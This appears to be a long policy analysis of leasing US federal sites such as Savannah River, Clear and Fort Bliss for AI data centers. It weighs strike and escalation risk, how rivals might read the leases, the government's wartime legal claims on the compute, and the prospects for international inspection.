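Even a limited attack could spread dangerous material. Savannah River holds tens of millions of gallons of radioactive liquid waste in underground tanks, as well as tritium and plutonium. The Department of Energy's *2017 SRS Community Preparedness Information Brochure* described emergency plans for neighboring areas that an incident at the site might affect, so officials evidently thought a release could cross the site boundary.

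In the 1990s, the Department of Energy reported that less than 5% of the site was developed and most of the rest was forest. A stray missile would probably hit trees unless the data center were close to the developed part. But a developer has good reasons to build close to it, since the roads and power lines are already there.

Much of the uranium waste stored at Paducah is uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moist air to form a toxic acid. The acid would be a greater immediate danger than the radiation. The best recent evidence on such attacks is fairly reassuring, since the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no rise in radiation outside Iran's enrichment sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. However, some of those plants were deep underground, while Paducah keeps its waste in steel cylinders outdoors.

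A radioactive release could also make a wider war more likely. Americans who saw evacuations around a nuclear site might regard a conventional missile strike as a radiological attack, and a president would find it harder to respond calmly.

### A break-even rule

Developers will probably build most of this compute with or without federal land, so the useful comparison is between a data center on a federal site and the same one on private land. Choosing the federal site could make a strike less likely, as supporters of the tripwire expect, and also make a strike more dangerous if it happened, as critics expect.

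Let s be the chance that a rival carries out a limited strike over some period, and let e be the chance that such a strike leads to someone using a nuclear weapon. The risk of nuclear use from this cause is

risk = s × e

Co-location lowers the risk only if s falls by a larger factor than e rises. If e triples, for example, s must fall by more than two thirds. The formula leaves out the danger of an all-out nuclear war that starts for some other reason, because that danger is about the same wherever the data center is.

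The table illustrates the rule with invented numbers for three kinds of site. The baseline is a private data center with a 1% chance of a limited strike over ten years and a 2% chance that such a strike would lead to nuclear use.

| Location | e | s must fall below | Guess at s | Risk (s × e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private land | 2% | (baseline) | 1% | 0.020% |
| Closed plant, such as Paducah | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.020% |
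| Live weapons plant, such as Savannah River | 3% | 0.67% | 0.8% | 0.024% |
| Warning radar, such as Clear | 10% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.040% |

At the closed plant, neither number changes much, because a strike there would not threaten the arsenal. The main added danger is toxic waste.

At the live weapons plant, e rises only modestly, because a president would have time to find out what had happened. A one-third drop in the number of strikes would be enough to offset that rise. The guess in the table is a one-fifth drop, so the risk goes up slightly, but a small change in either number would reverse that result.

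The radar has the largest effect on both numbers. A rival would be much more afraid to strike, and the table is based on the assumption that this fear prevents six strikes in ten. The total risk is still double that on private land, because each remaining strike is five times as likely to lead to nuclear use. If fear prevented nine strikes in ten, the risk would fall to 0.010%, half the figure for private land. The risk would also be lower than on private land if fear prevented six in ten and e only doubled. The argument for the tripwire is therefore logically consistent, but its supporters have to believe either that deterrence at Clear would be extremely strong or that the United States would stay fairly calm after an attack on its warning system.

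#### Strikes that move elsewhere

The calculation for Clear favors the tripwire because it assumes that the six in ten attackers who are deterred would not strike anywhere else. If they bombed a private campus instead, they would add 0.6% × 2%, or 0.012 percentage points, to the risk and bring the total to 0.052%.

Even if every attacker avoided Clear and bombed a private campus instead, the risk would only return to the original 0.020%, so diverting missiles to another data center cannot make co-location safer than building on private land. Co-location could be safer if it led rivals to use hacking instead of missiles.

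#### The attackers who remain

The formula also treats s and e as independent, though they probably aren't. A tripwire would deter cautious governments first. Governments that attacked anyway would be unusually desperate or would not have understood the danger, and either kind might handle the hours after the attack badly. So e would tend to rise as s fell, and the break-even point would be harder to reach than the table suggests.

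Under any of these numbers, most limited strikes would not lead to nuclear use. In the Savannah River example, 97 out of 100 would not. People living nearby might reasonably care more about the waste tanks than about a small change in the chance of nuclear war, but the rule counts the tanks only if a release makes escalation more likely. The rule could include them by adding a term for the harm from each strike that stays limited. That would count against the weapons plant and, to a lesser degree, the closed one.

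### What would narrow the estimates

The rule depends only on the two ratios: how many times more dangerous a strike becomes at a given site, and by what factor the number of strikes would fall. We can therefore apply it without knowing the chance that a strike on Alaska would start a nuclear war, which nobody can measure.

War games could help with both. Researchers could give teams of former officials the same AI crisis and change only the data center's location between games, placing it beside a radar, beside a weapons plant, or on private land. One team would decide whether to strike, and another how to respond. Players face no real consequences, so their choices would be a poor guide to how often governments would attack. Differences in their choices between locations would be more informative, particularly if Chinese or Russian participants took part.

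Two attacks on Russia bear on e. In May 2024, a year before the attack on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian missile-warning radar near Armavir. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack. This is some evidence that nuclear powers can tolerate attacks on their warning systems or forces, and it suggests that e at Clear might be lower than critics fear. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian officers had little reason to think it was preparing a nuclear strike. American officers could not dismiss that possibility if the missiles came from China or Russia.

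Information about the sites would be easier to get. Amentum still faces safety and security evaluations at Savannah River, and NNSA could use them to study a missile strike as well as the usual accidents and intruders. If the study found several miles of separation and independent power, e at Savannah River would be close to its value on private land.

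## Would rivals see a state AGI program?

The chance of a strike, s in the break-even rule, also depends on what a rival thinks an American data center is for. Most governments would tolerate a company that rents cheap land to train a chatbot. A state AGI program would worry them much more, because the US government might use the result against them. If data centers on weapons sites looked like part of such a program, they could raise s by more than a tripwire lowered it.

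The appearance of a state AGI program would matter less to a rival that already expects AGI to decide which country dominates. Such a rival would fear a model built by OpenAI almost as much as one built by the Energy Department, because it would expect Washington to get hold of either. The appearance of a state program could do more to alarm governments that are still undecided about AGI.

### What looks like a state program

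American officials have supplied much of the evidence themselves. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the first four sites in July 2025, he called using Energy Department land "a bold step to accelerate the next Manhattan Project", according to the department. Joel Bradburne, who then ran the department's cleanup office, said Oak Ridge could play a part in "Manhattan Project 2.0", Pounds reported.

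Both men were probably thinking of the project's size and urgency. A foreign analyst might think instead of the bombs it produced, which the United States dropped on two cities within a month of the first test. The comparison would seem fairly literal at Savannah River, where the data center's landlord would be the agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to The Washington Times (2024). This was the commission's top recommendation, and its members approved the whole report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024).

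But the commission can only advise, and Congress does not appear to have created the program. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens instead with a proposal for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions.

#### The Genesis Mission

Trump came closer to a state program in November 2025, when he signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, secure cloud computing and the government's scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and said it would draw on "production plants, and national security sites", a description that fits Savannah River.

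The order never mentions AGI. Its stated purpose is faster research in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors, and the administration hopes to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*. But seven of the 26 challenges the department published for Genesis focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One would use AI to speed the handoff from warhead designers to manufacturers. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security researcher, told the magazine that nobody is proposing to let AI decide on a nuclear launch.

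Genesis and the land program are separate, but a foreign analyst could easily confuse them. The Energy Department runs both. At the Portsmouth launch in March 2026, the department said the project would support research in fusion, quantum computing and "national security applications", AP reported. Fusion and quantum science are also among Trump's priorities for Genesis.

The administration's vocabulary makes the confusion worse. The Department of Energy now describes Genesis as a way to harness "Super Intelligence (SI)", a term Trump officials use for AI in general. AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to sabotage each other to prevent that kind of AI.

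#### A cabinet secretary and the Portsmouth tenant

*NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) cites a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which company would get the government-owned electricity at Portsmouth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had approached him about the site. OpenAI signed its leases in August.

An official who helps decide which AI developer gets up to ten gigawatts is also helping to decide which one leads the industry. That is some evidence of state direction, but Lutnick may have had ordinary financial reasons for getting involved. Japan agreed to pay for the gas plants in return for lower tariffs. Under terms that are not yet final, the two governments would share the money from selling the power until Japan recovered its investment, and the United States would then keep 90%. Lutnick would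 therefore want a tenant that could pay its bills for decades.

#### The accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

In September 2026, Trump signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

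The accord leaves the companies in charge of their own models, which is hard to reconcile with a government takeover. But an analyst who knew only the force's name, and that an intelligence chief had been appointed to lead it, might assume that it was building AI.

### What looks like ordinary leasing

The best evidence against a state program is that private companies are paying for the data centers. Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, said in October that no public dollars were involved at Portsmouth, according to Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. His claim seems right for the data center, which SB Energy will build, own and operate, as Plant Services reported. It is more doubtful for the power supply, because under the plan Smith describes, the US government would pay SB Energy a fee to run the gas plant.

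The projects would also sell much of their output on the open market, including Portsmouth's surplus electricity and any computing the military does not take.

Private companies' involvement would not by itself rule out a state program, because companies also did much of the work of the original Manhattan Project. DuPont built the reactors that made the project's plutonium, and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge. But the government paid for the plants, owned them, set the goal and took everything they made. The government plans to do none of this at the leased data centers, except for taking the Army's share of the computing at two bases.

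A government gathering compute for a secret project would also be unlikely to leave most of the country's supply on private land. A skeptic could reply that Washington doesn't need to own the computers if it can take control of them in an emergency. Its legal powers determine how easily it could do that.

### How a search for cheap land could alarm a rival

In a security dilemma, one country takes a step to protect itself, another, unsure of the motive, responds, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI data centers meet the second condition because the same chips can run a shopping assistant or help plan a war.

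The land program could start a security dilemma even though its main purpose is to find land and power. Suppose Amentum signs its lease at Savannah River, and satellites photograph a huge building going up on a nuclear weapons site. A Chinese analyst couldn't tell from the photographs what the chips inside were doing. The analyst would have good reason to assume the worst, because China could miss a serious threat if it mistook a weapons project for a commercial building, but would waste only some money if it made the opposite mistake.

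Chinese leaders might then spend more on AGI, try harder to steal American model weights, or prepare to sabotage the data center. American intelligence would probably discover some of this. Officials in Washington could cite it as proof that China was racing for AGI and argue for more data centers or a real state program.

There is little evidence that rivals see a state AGI program. On December 23, 2025, a month after Trump launched Genesis, China began operating a national AI network for scientific research that connects more than 30 institutions. China must have started work on it before Trump signed his order, because nobody could plan and build a network of that size in a month. The Montenegrin outlet Mondo still called it a "direct answer" to Trump's Manhattan Project in *Kinezi pustili u rad AI megamrežu i pretekli Ameriku*, which drew on the South China Morning Post.

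The United States could also misread China. An article in The Wire China, written when the Trump administration still seemed skeptical about AGI, argued that China did not appear to be racing toward it. If so, the congressional commission wanted a crash program to win a race that China had not entered.

Beijing can also see American policies that are far more threatening than leases. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Those limits hurt China directly, so its analysts would probably give them more weight than a lease in South Carolina. The limits would also make it harder for those analysts to believe that the lease was only about cheap land.

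American officials could change the language without giving anything up. Firstpost reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, compared Genesis to the Apollo program. Apollo was as ambitious as the Manhattan Project, but its goal was to land on the moon.

### What Chinese and Russian sources have said

Two commentaries in China-focused publications dismissed the comparison with the Manhattan Project. A writer in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, argued that Genesis depends so heavily on technology companies that the US government has gone from "sovereign owner to a mere tenant". An article on the website China-US Focus pointed out that the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort with a clear goal, and argued that no country can monopolize technology today.

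If Chinese officials agree, they worry less about the Manhattan language than critics of the land program might expect. But two opinion articles are weak evidence of what a government thinks, and both are about Genesis. In the land program, the US government does own the land that the companies lease.

China's state media have also criticized the commission that proposed the AGI program. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a China Daily article, attacked the commission's 2024 report but led with its proposals to restrict trade, so the article is poor evidence of how Beijing reacted to the AGI recommendation.

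Chinese officials have been friendlier in public. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" on super intelligence, though it kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. Chinese diplomats evidently know that the Americans have renamed AI, so they, at least, are unlikely to mistake every mention of "super intelligence" for an AGI program.

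Officials made these statements around summits, when both governments wanted to report progress. None of the statements is about the leased sites, so they do not show whether those sites alarm Beijing.

There is even less evidence from Russia. The state news agency Sputnik covered the American talks with China in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but only relayed what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said about them. Moscow may still be interested, since Russian planners have watched Clear and Savannah River for decades for other reasons, and governments seldom publish what their intelligence agencies conclude.

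### Four signs to watch

Four facts would help an outsider tell a lease from a state program: who owns the chips, who decides what models are trained on them, who may enter the building, and who gets the output. In the table, "private" means companies have control, "mixed" means they would share control with the government, and "unknown" means the public terms do not settle the question. Oak Ridge and Idaho are missing because neither has a chosen developer or published terms of this kind.

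| Project | Chips | Training goals | Entry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | Private | Private (OpenAI) | Unknown | Mostly private |
| Paducah | Probably private | Unknown; no customer yet | Unknown | Probably private |
| Savannah River | Unknown | Unknown; no customer yet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fort Bliss and Dugway | Probably private | Mixed | Probably mixed | Mixed |
| Air Force bases | Private | Private | Mixed if the fence stays put | Private unless the military buys some |
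| Army's nine bases | Probably private | Unknown | Mixed if the developer builds for Top Secret work | Unknown |

None of the projects counts as a state program on any of the four signs. Portsmouth, by far the largest, looks the most commercial. OpenAI would use the computers, and in July Nvidia was discussing how to help OpenAI pay for the chips. OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract, so the military could use some of what it produces at Portsmouth, but the same is true of what it produces elsewhere.

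The government's influence at Portsmouth is mainly over electricity, which the four signs don't cover. If Lutnick or a successor could cut off power to a tenant that refused a government request, the private scores would mean much less. A published power contract with fixed terms would ease this concern.

Fort Bliss and Dugway are mixed cases because the Army would take computing as rent. The Army would look like a partner if it used half of the computers, but if it used one percent, it would have little say over how the rest were used. Publishing the Army's share would therefore help foreign analysts as well as American taxpayers.

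Savannah River would probably worry a rival most, and more questions about it remain unanswered than about any other site. NNSA could answer some of them before it signs a lease by naming the customer and saying whether any of the computing will go to weapons work. If some of it will, a rival's suspicion would be partly correct, and explanations would not remove it.

#### What an outsider can check

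Some signs are much easier to check than others. Company filings can reveal who owns the chips. Job advertisements would show whether technicians need a security clearance, and satellites can photograph a new fence. OpenAI's public products are a rough check on output, because a company that kept adding chips but stopped releasing models would arouse suspicion.

Training goals are what a rival would most want to know, but they are also the hardest to check, since a company can change what it trains in an afternoon without altering anything visible from outside. A cautious analyst would look for several signs changing together, such as new clearance requirements, a large government contract and fewer public releases, because any one of them could have an innocent explanation.

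### A channel for explaining the leases

Washington could also explain the leases to Beijing directly. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the White House in September, they agreed to hold the next round in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent said on November 10 that one aim was to prevent misunderstandings, and that the countries expected to compare how they test advanced models before release.

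Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether officials also held the formal round of talks planned for that month.

The incident channel seems to have a narrower purpose than explaining data centers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he told the US government broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

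Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would also count deliberate attacks that use AI, and she thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A channel that worked this way could help if an AI agent disrupted the radars at Clear, but it would help less after a missile strike because Washington would doubt the attacker's explanation.

The wider talks are a better place to discuss the leases. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts who the tenants are, how much computing the military will receive, and why the government chose those sites. They could provide copies of the leases, which would be more convincing than a verbal assurance because the companies' lenders and shareholders rely on the same documents. In return, they could ask China to describe its own large data centers.

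Beijing would have reason to doubt such assurances, since a government hiding a state program would offer them too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The talks also leave out Russia, whose missiles the radars at Clear were built to detect.

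## Who would control the compute in a war?

A rival's fear of the leased sites depends partly on how easily the US government could take over the computers. In a war, the government might claim the land, the power, a contracted share of the computing, or the whole data center, including the chips and the models on them. It has a strong right to the land, but no lease offered so far appears to give it a right to the chips.

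### The land

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers leases of military land that a service does not need for the time being. The service secretary must be able to revoke a lease at any time, unless the secretary decides that omitting this right would promote national defense or serve the public interest. The Army could therefore revoke the 50-year leases planned at Fort Bliss and Dugway at any time, unless it agreed to give up that right.

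Lenders would want the Army to agree, but the Army took a firm position on this in its November offer for nine other bases. It has not published the terms for Fort Bliss.

The Energy Department relies on other laws. The Department of Energy (2025) told bidders at Oak Ridge that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets it lease land to outsiders, and that the lease would cover only the use of the land. A second law (reproduced on OpenJurist) covers property at sites the department is closing or reconfiguring, a description that fits Paducah and Portsmouth better than Savannah River. Leases under this second law can last no more than ten years, except for some that include an option.

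The Energy Department wanted a longer lease of 20 to 30 years at Oak Ridge and the right to approve the tenant's mergers, according to the procurement website Sweetspot. In Idaho, it planned separate lease periods for development, construction and operation, according to Holland & Knight (2025). This would probably make it easier to withdraw before anyone installed chips.

Latitude Media's *How Trump’s attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* points out that the department's leasing laws, unlike the law governing offshore wind and oil leases, have no formula for compensating a tenant whose lease the government cancels. Section 2667 has none either, so a tenant's protection would depend mostly on the terms it had negotiated.

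### The power

The Army's 14-day backup requirement and the Air Force's right of first refusal apply when the public grid fails, so neither would apply in a Pacific war that left the Texas grid running.

During a war or an emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate or deliver electricity where it is most needed. This power does not depend on a lease and also covers plants on private land, although lawyers might dispute whether it covers a plant that serves only one data center.

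The government's claim to the compute could be strongest at Portsmouth, because its planned stake in the gas plants would give it influence over the buildings on private land too. However, controlling the electricity only lets an official shut the computers down, not run the Army's work on them.

### A share of the computing

Section 2667 allows the Army to take computing as rent at Fort Bliss and Dugway, because it lets a tenant pay with services related to activities on the land. The Army would be entitled only to its share of the computing. TechRadar's *US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' base land* describes the developers as "wholly in control" of the data centers, and the U.S. Army said the developers would operate, maintain and eventually decommission them.

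The law also makes it hard to enlarge that share through the lease, because a lease cannot commit the Army to pay more than $500,000 a year. If a megawatt of AI computing costs roughly $9 million a year, $500,000 would buy about 55 kilowatts, less than one rack of Nvidia's recent AI servers can use. To get an option to buy the rest of the campus in wartime, the Army would need a separate contract.

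It might instead negotiate a rent that rises in an emergency, say from 1% of the computing to 20% for three months. Carlyle would presumably want something in return, and its other customers would need to know that they could lose access to their servers.

### The whole data center

#### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the government's most practical way to get computing that it has not already reserved. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it before its other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The government still pays the company. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic, including to prioritize vaccine contracts.

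The Congressional Research Service adds that the president must find that the product is scarce and essential, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without causing serious hardship in the civilian market. The act itself sets that condition for controlling the product's general distribution to civilians, so the condition might not apply to a single order for one company's servers.

Commerce Department rules also limit these orders. A supplier can reject an order for a service it doesn't provide, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer that only rents out buildings and power could therefore tell the Army to send its order to the company that runs the servers.

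The Defense Production Act expires periodically, and most of it was due to lapse on September 30, 2026. A draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move that date to December 11, and Congress passed a spending law that runs to the same day (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The extension probably became law as part of it, since Trump announced in October that he would use the act to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

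A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 would extend the act to 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. In a major war, a president could easily meet that condition by declaring a national emergency.

When the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies can't place new priority contracts, though existing ones stay in force, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, dates one lapse from October 1990 through August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War. The United States still won, so a lapse need not be disastrous, but one could make it harder for the Army to get the use of chips it doesn't own.

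#### Seizure

A priority order leaves the company in charge of its property. Seizing the property is much harder. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. Congress had not given him that power and had rejected a similar one five years earlier.

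The servers at Fort Bliss would be private property, as the mills were, even though the Army owns the land under them, so a president would need a law authorizing their seizure. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. Congress wrote that law with factories in mind, and no court seems to have decided whether it covers computing. Congress could settle the question with a new law, perhaps within days if the country were under attack.

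Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 might also apply. It allows the president, after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, to close wire communication facilities or put them under a federal agency's control. The law clearly covers telephone networks and probably covers the cables that connect a data center to its users. It is harder to argue that it covers servers that are training a model, because training is computation rather than communication. But the government could still cut a data center off from its customers by controlling the cables.

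#### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even in wartime. In 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept it for more than three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the Army had to pay the owners for the use of the building and machines and for any lasting loss of the customers on their delivery routes. A cloud company whose customers left during a government takeover could make a similar argument.

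The customers would have a weaker claim to compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for a year. A firm called Omnia had a contract to buy some of that plate cheaply and lost its expected profit. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract.

### What federal land adds

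The table compares a data center on federal land with the same company's data center on private land.

| Claim | Main legal basis | Main limit | What federal land adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Section 2667 or the Energy Department's leasing laws | Lease terms; the servers still belong to their owner | Usually a right to end the lease; on private land the government would have to buy or condemn the site |
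| Power | Lease terms; Federal Power Act | Backup terms apply only when the grid fails | A backup supply for the base |
| Share of computing | Lease, with computing as rent | The agreed share; $500,000 limit on yearly payments | Computing without yearly funding from Congress |
| Whole data center | Priority orders; seizure only under an act of Congress | The government must pay | No extra right to the chips or models |

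Federal land also makes it easier for the government to enter a data center. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that the government may keep inspection rights and that tenants must often meet federal security requirements throughout construction and operation. If the data center is inside a base's fence, the base commander can also decide who enters.

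None of this gives the Army ownership of the servers. It would own some only if a lease transferred them, for example as rent. A right to the servers would not give the Army access to the models, because an AI company can encrypt its model weights and keep the keys elsewhere.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic without trying to seize anything. It wanted the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", and he issued the formal decision four days later, on March 3.

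Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its limits. The Pentagon does not appear to have used the act. Instead, it began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products for Pentagon work.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the Pentagon used two laws. In August a federal judge in California called the designation under the first law "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That law mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems. The second covers "any person" able to disrupt them, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law*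 (2026), a conservative commentary from PJ Media.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the second law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but ruled that its motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks.

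That ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, argues that the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

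The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over a model, not servers, so it only partly indicates what would happen in a war. The Pentagon could cut off Anthropic because other companies sold similar models. Cutting off a data center it needed would not give it more computing, so in a shortage it would have a stronger reason to use priority orders.

Under the ruling, the Pentagon still has some influence over its tenants. If an AI company at Fort Bliss refused certain military uses, the Army could exclude its products from military work, and Carlyle might then prefer other customers. Anthropic also had no government lease to lose.

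### The Army wants all of Fort Bliss

Suppose Carlyle has finished the three-gigawatt campus at Fort Bliss, and the lease gives the Army 1% of the computing, or 30 megawatts. An AI company uses half of the rest to train a model, and a cloud company uses the other half to serve hospitals, banks and shops. Then a war begins in the Pacific, and the Army wants the entire campus to analyze satellite images and direct drones.

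The Army could use its own 30 megawatts immediately, but it would have to buy the rest. At $9 million a megawatt, the whole campus would cost about $27 billion a year, or more than $2 billion a month, and Congress would have to provide the money.

The companies might sell some of the compute voluntarily. The AI company could save its work and pause training for a few months, which would be expensive but would endanger nobody. A hospital can't pause its patient records, so a sensible Army would ask for the training servers first. Those alone would give it nearly 1,500 megawatts.

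If the AI company refused, the president could use a priority order, provided the Defense Production Act was in force. The company would have to serve the Army first, and Section 707, which does not expire with the rest of the act, would protect it from lawsuits by customers whose work it had delayed. The company might still argue that its regular terms prohibit some military uses, which would revive the Anthropic dispute during a war. That argument would be weaker if the Army wanted only the servers and planned to run its own software on them.

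The Army could also threaten to revoke the lease. The threat might work well in negotiations, but carrying it out would be foolish. The Army would recover 1,384 acres of desert, but it would probably lose the technicians who knew how to run the campus, the chip owners could demand their equipment back, and developers at other bases would notice. Closing the gate to the tenant's workers would have a similar result, since the servers would start to fail with no one to repair them.

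Seizing the campus would require an act of Congress, and the government would owe compensation. The hospitals and banks would probably get nothing from the government, for the same reason that Omnia didn't. Like most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf, they would have to rely on copies of their data elsewhere.

The Army might struggle to use the whole campus anyway. It would have to move its software and data to unfamiliar machines, and it could not put secret material on them until it had secured the buildings and the staff had security clearances. In the first weeks of a war it could probably use only a fraction of the campus's 3,000 megawatts.

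Almost all of this would happen the same way if Carlyle had built on a private ranch outside El Paso. The Army could have reserved 30 megawatts there under an ordinary contract, and the president could have issued the same priority order. The only difference is that the Army couldn't threaten to end the lease or close the gate.

### What an enemy would believe

An enemy might attack before the Army claimed any of the computing power. Under the laws of war, a building can become a military objective because of its "purpose" as well as its present use, and lawyers generally take purpose to mean intended future use. An enemy could argue that the Army intended to take over the data center campus at Fort Bliss in a war, so the whole campus was a lawful target from the first day.

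The argument that these data centers are military objectives is weak if it rests only on the Defense Production Act. The president could send a priority order to nearly any American company, so the same reasoning would make bakeries and shoe factories military objectives. An enemy would need evidence of a plan to put the particular site to military use. A clause raising the Army's share of the compute in wartime would be good evidence, and so would a military exercise that rehearsed taking over the servers.

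Foreign readers already know about the Army's share. A Chinese article by 李, *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), reports that the Army's long-term aim is a campus that combines commercial computing, sensitive military data and its own power supply. An enemy planner who read it might reasonably expect the military's share to grow in a war, even though the lease might not allow that.

Such a planner would also have a reason to strike early. Destroying the campus in the first hours of a war would deny the Army computing that it might otherwise use for months, and would kill fewer soldiers than an attack on the barracks next door. Civilian customers would lose their servers before the Army had asked to use any of them.

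A published limit on the Army's share of the compute and a separate building for the Army's servers would weaken an enemy's case for attacking the data center. But the enemy would know that no lease can stop the president from issuing a priority order at short notice.

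## Could international inspectors enter these sites?

A rival would have less reason to fear the data centers if its own inspectors, or neutral ones, could check what the computers were doing. No AI treaty provides for this, and the talks between the United States and China are at an early stage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could easily disrupt them. But some of the leases would run for 50 years, and the mistrust between the two countries could ease before they end.

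Foreign inspectors have already had access to at least five of the sites in the federal program, although pessimists think a military base or weapons plant is the worst place for a data center that foreigners may one day need to inspect.

### What inspectors would need to check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying limits on AI, seven of which include on-site inspectors. The inspectors would mainly count the chips, measure their power use, and find out what models the chips are training.

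The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would give each country 120 days to move its AI chips into declared data centers. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would also provide a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days.

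Inspectors could check much of the register without visiting the sites, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and keep production and sales records. They would still have to go inside to confirm that the chips were in the racks. After that, they could monitor everything that enters or leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this jointly and pointing cameras at the chips.

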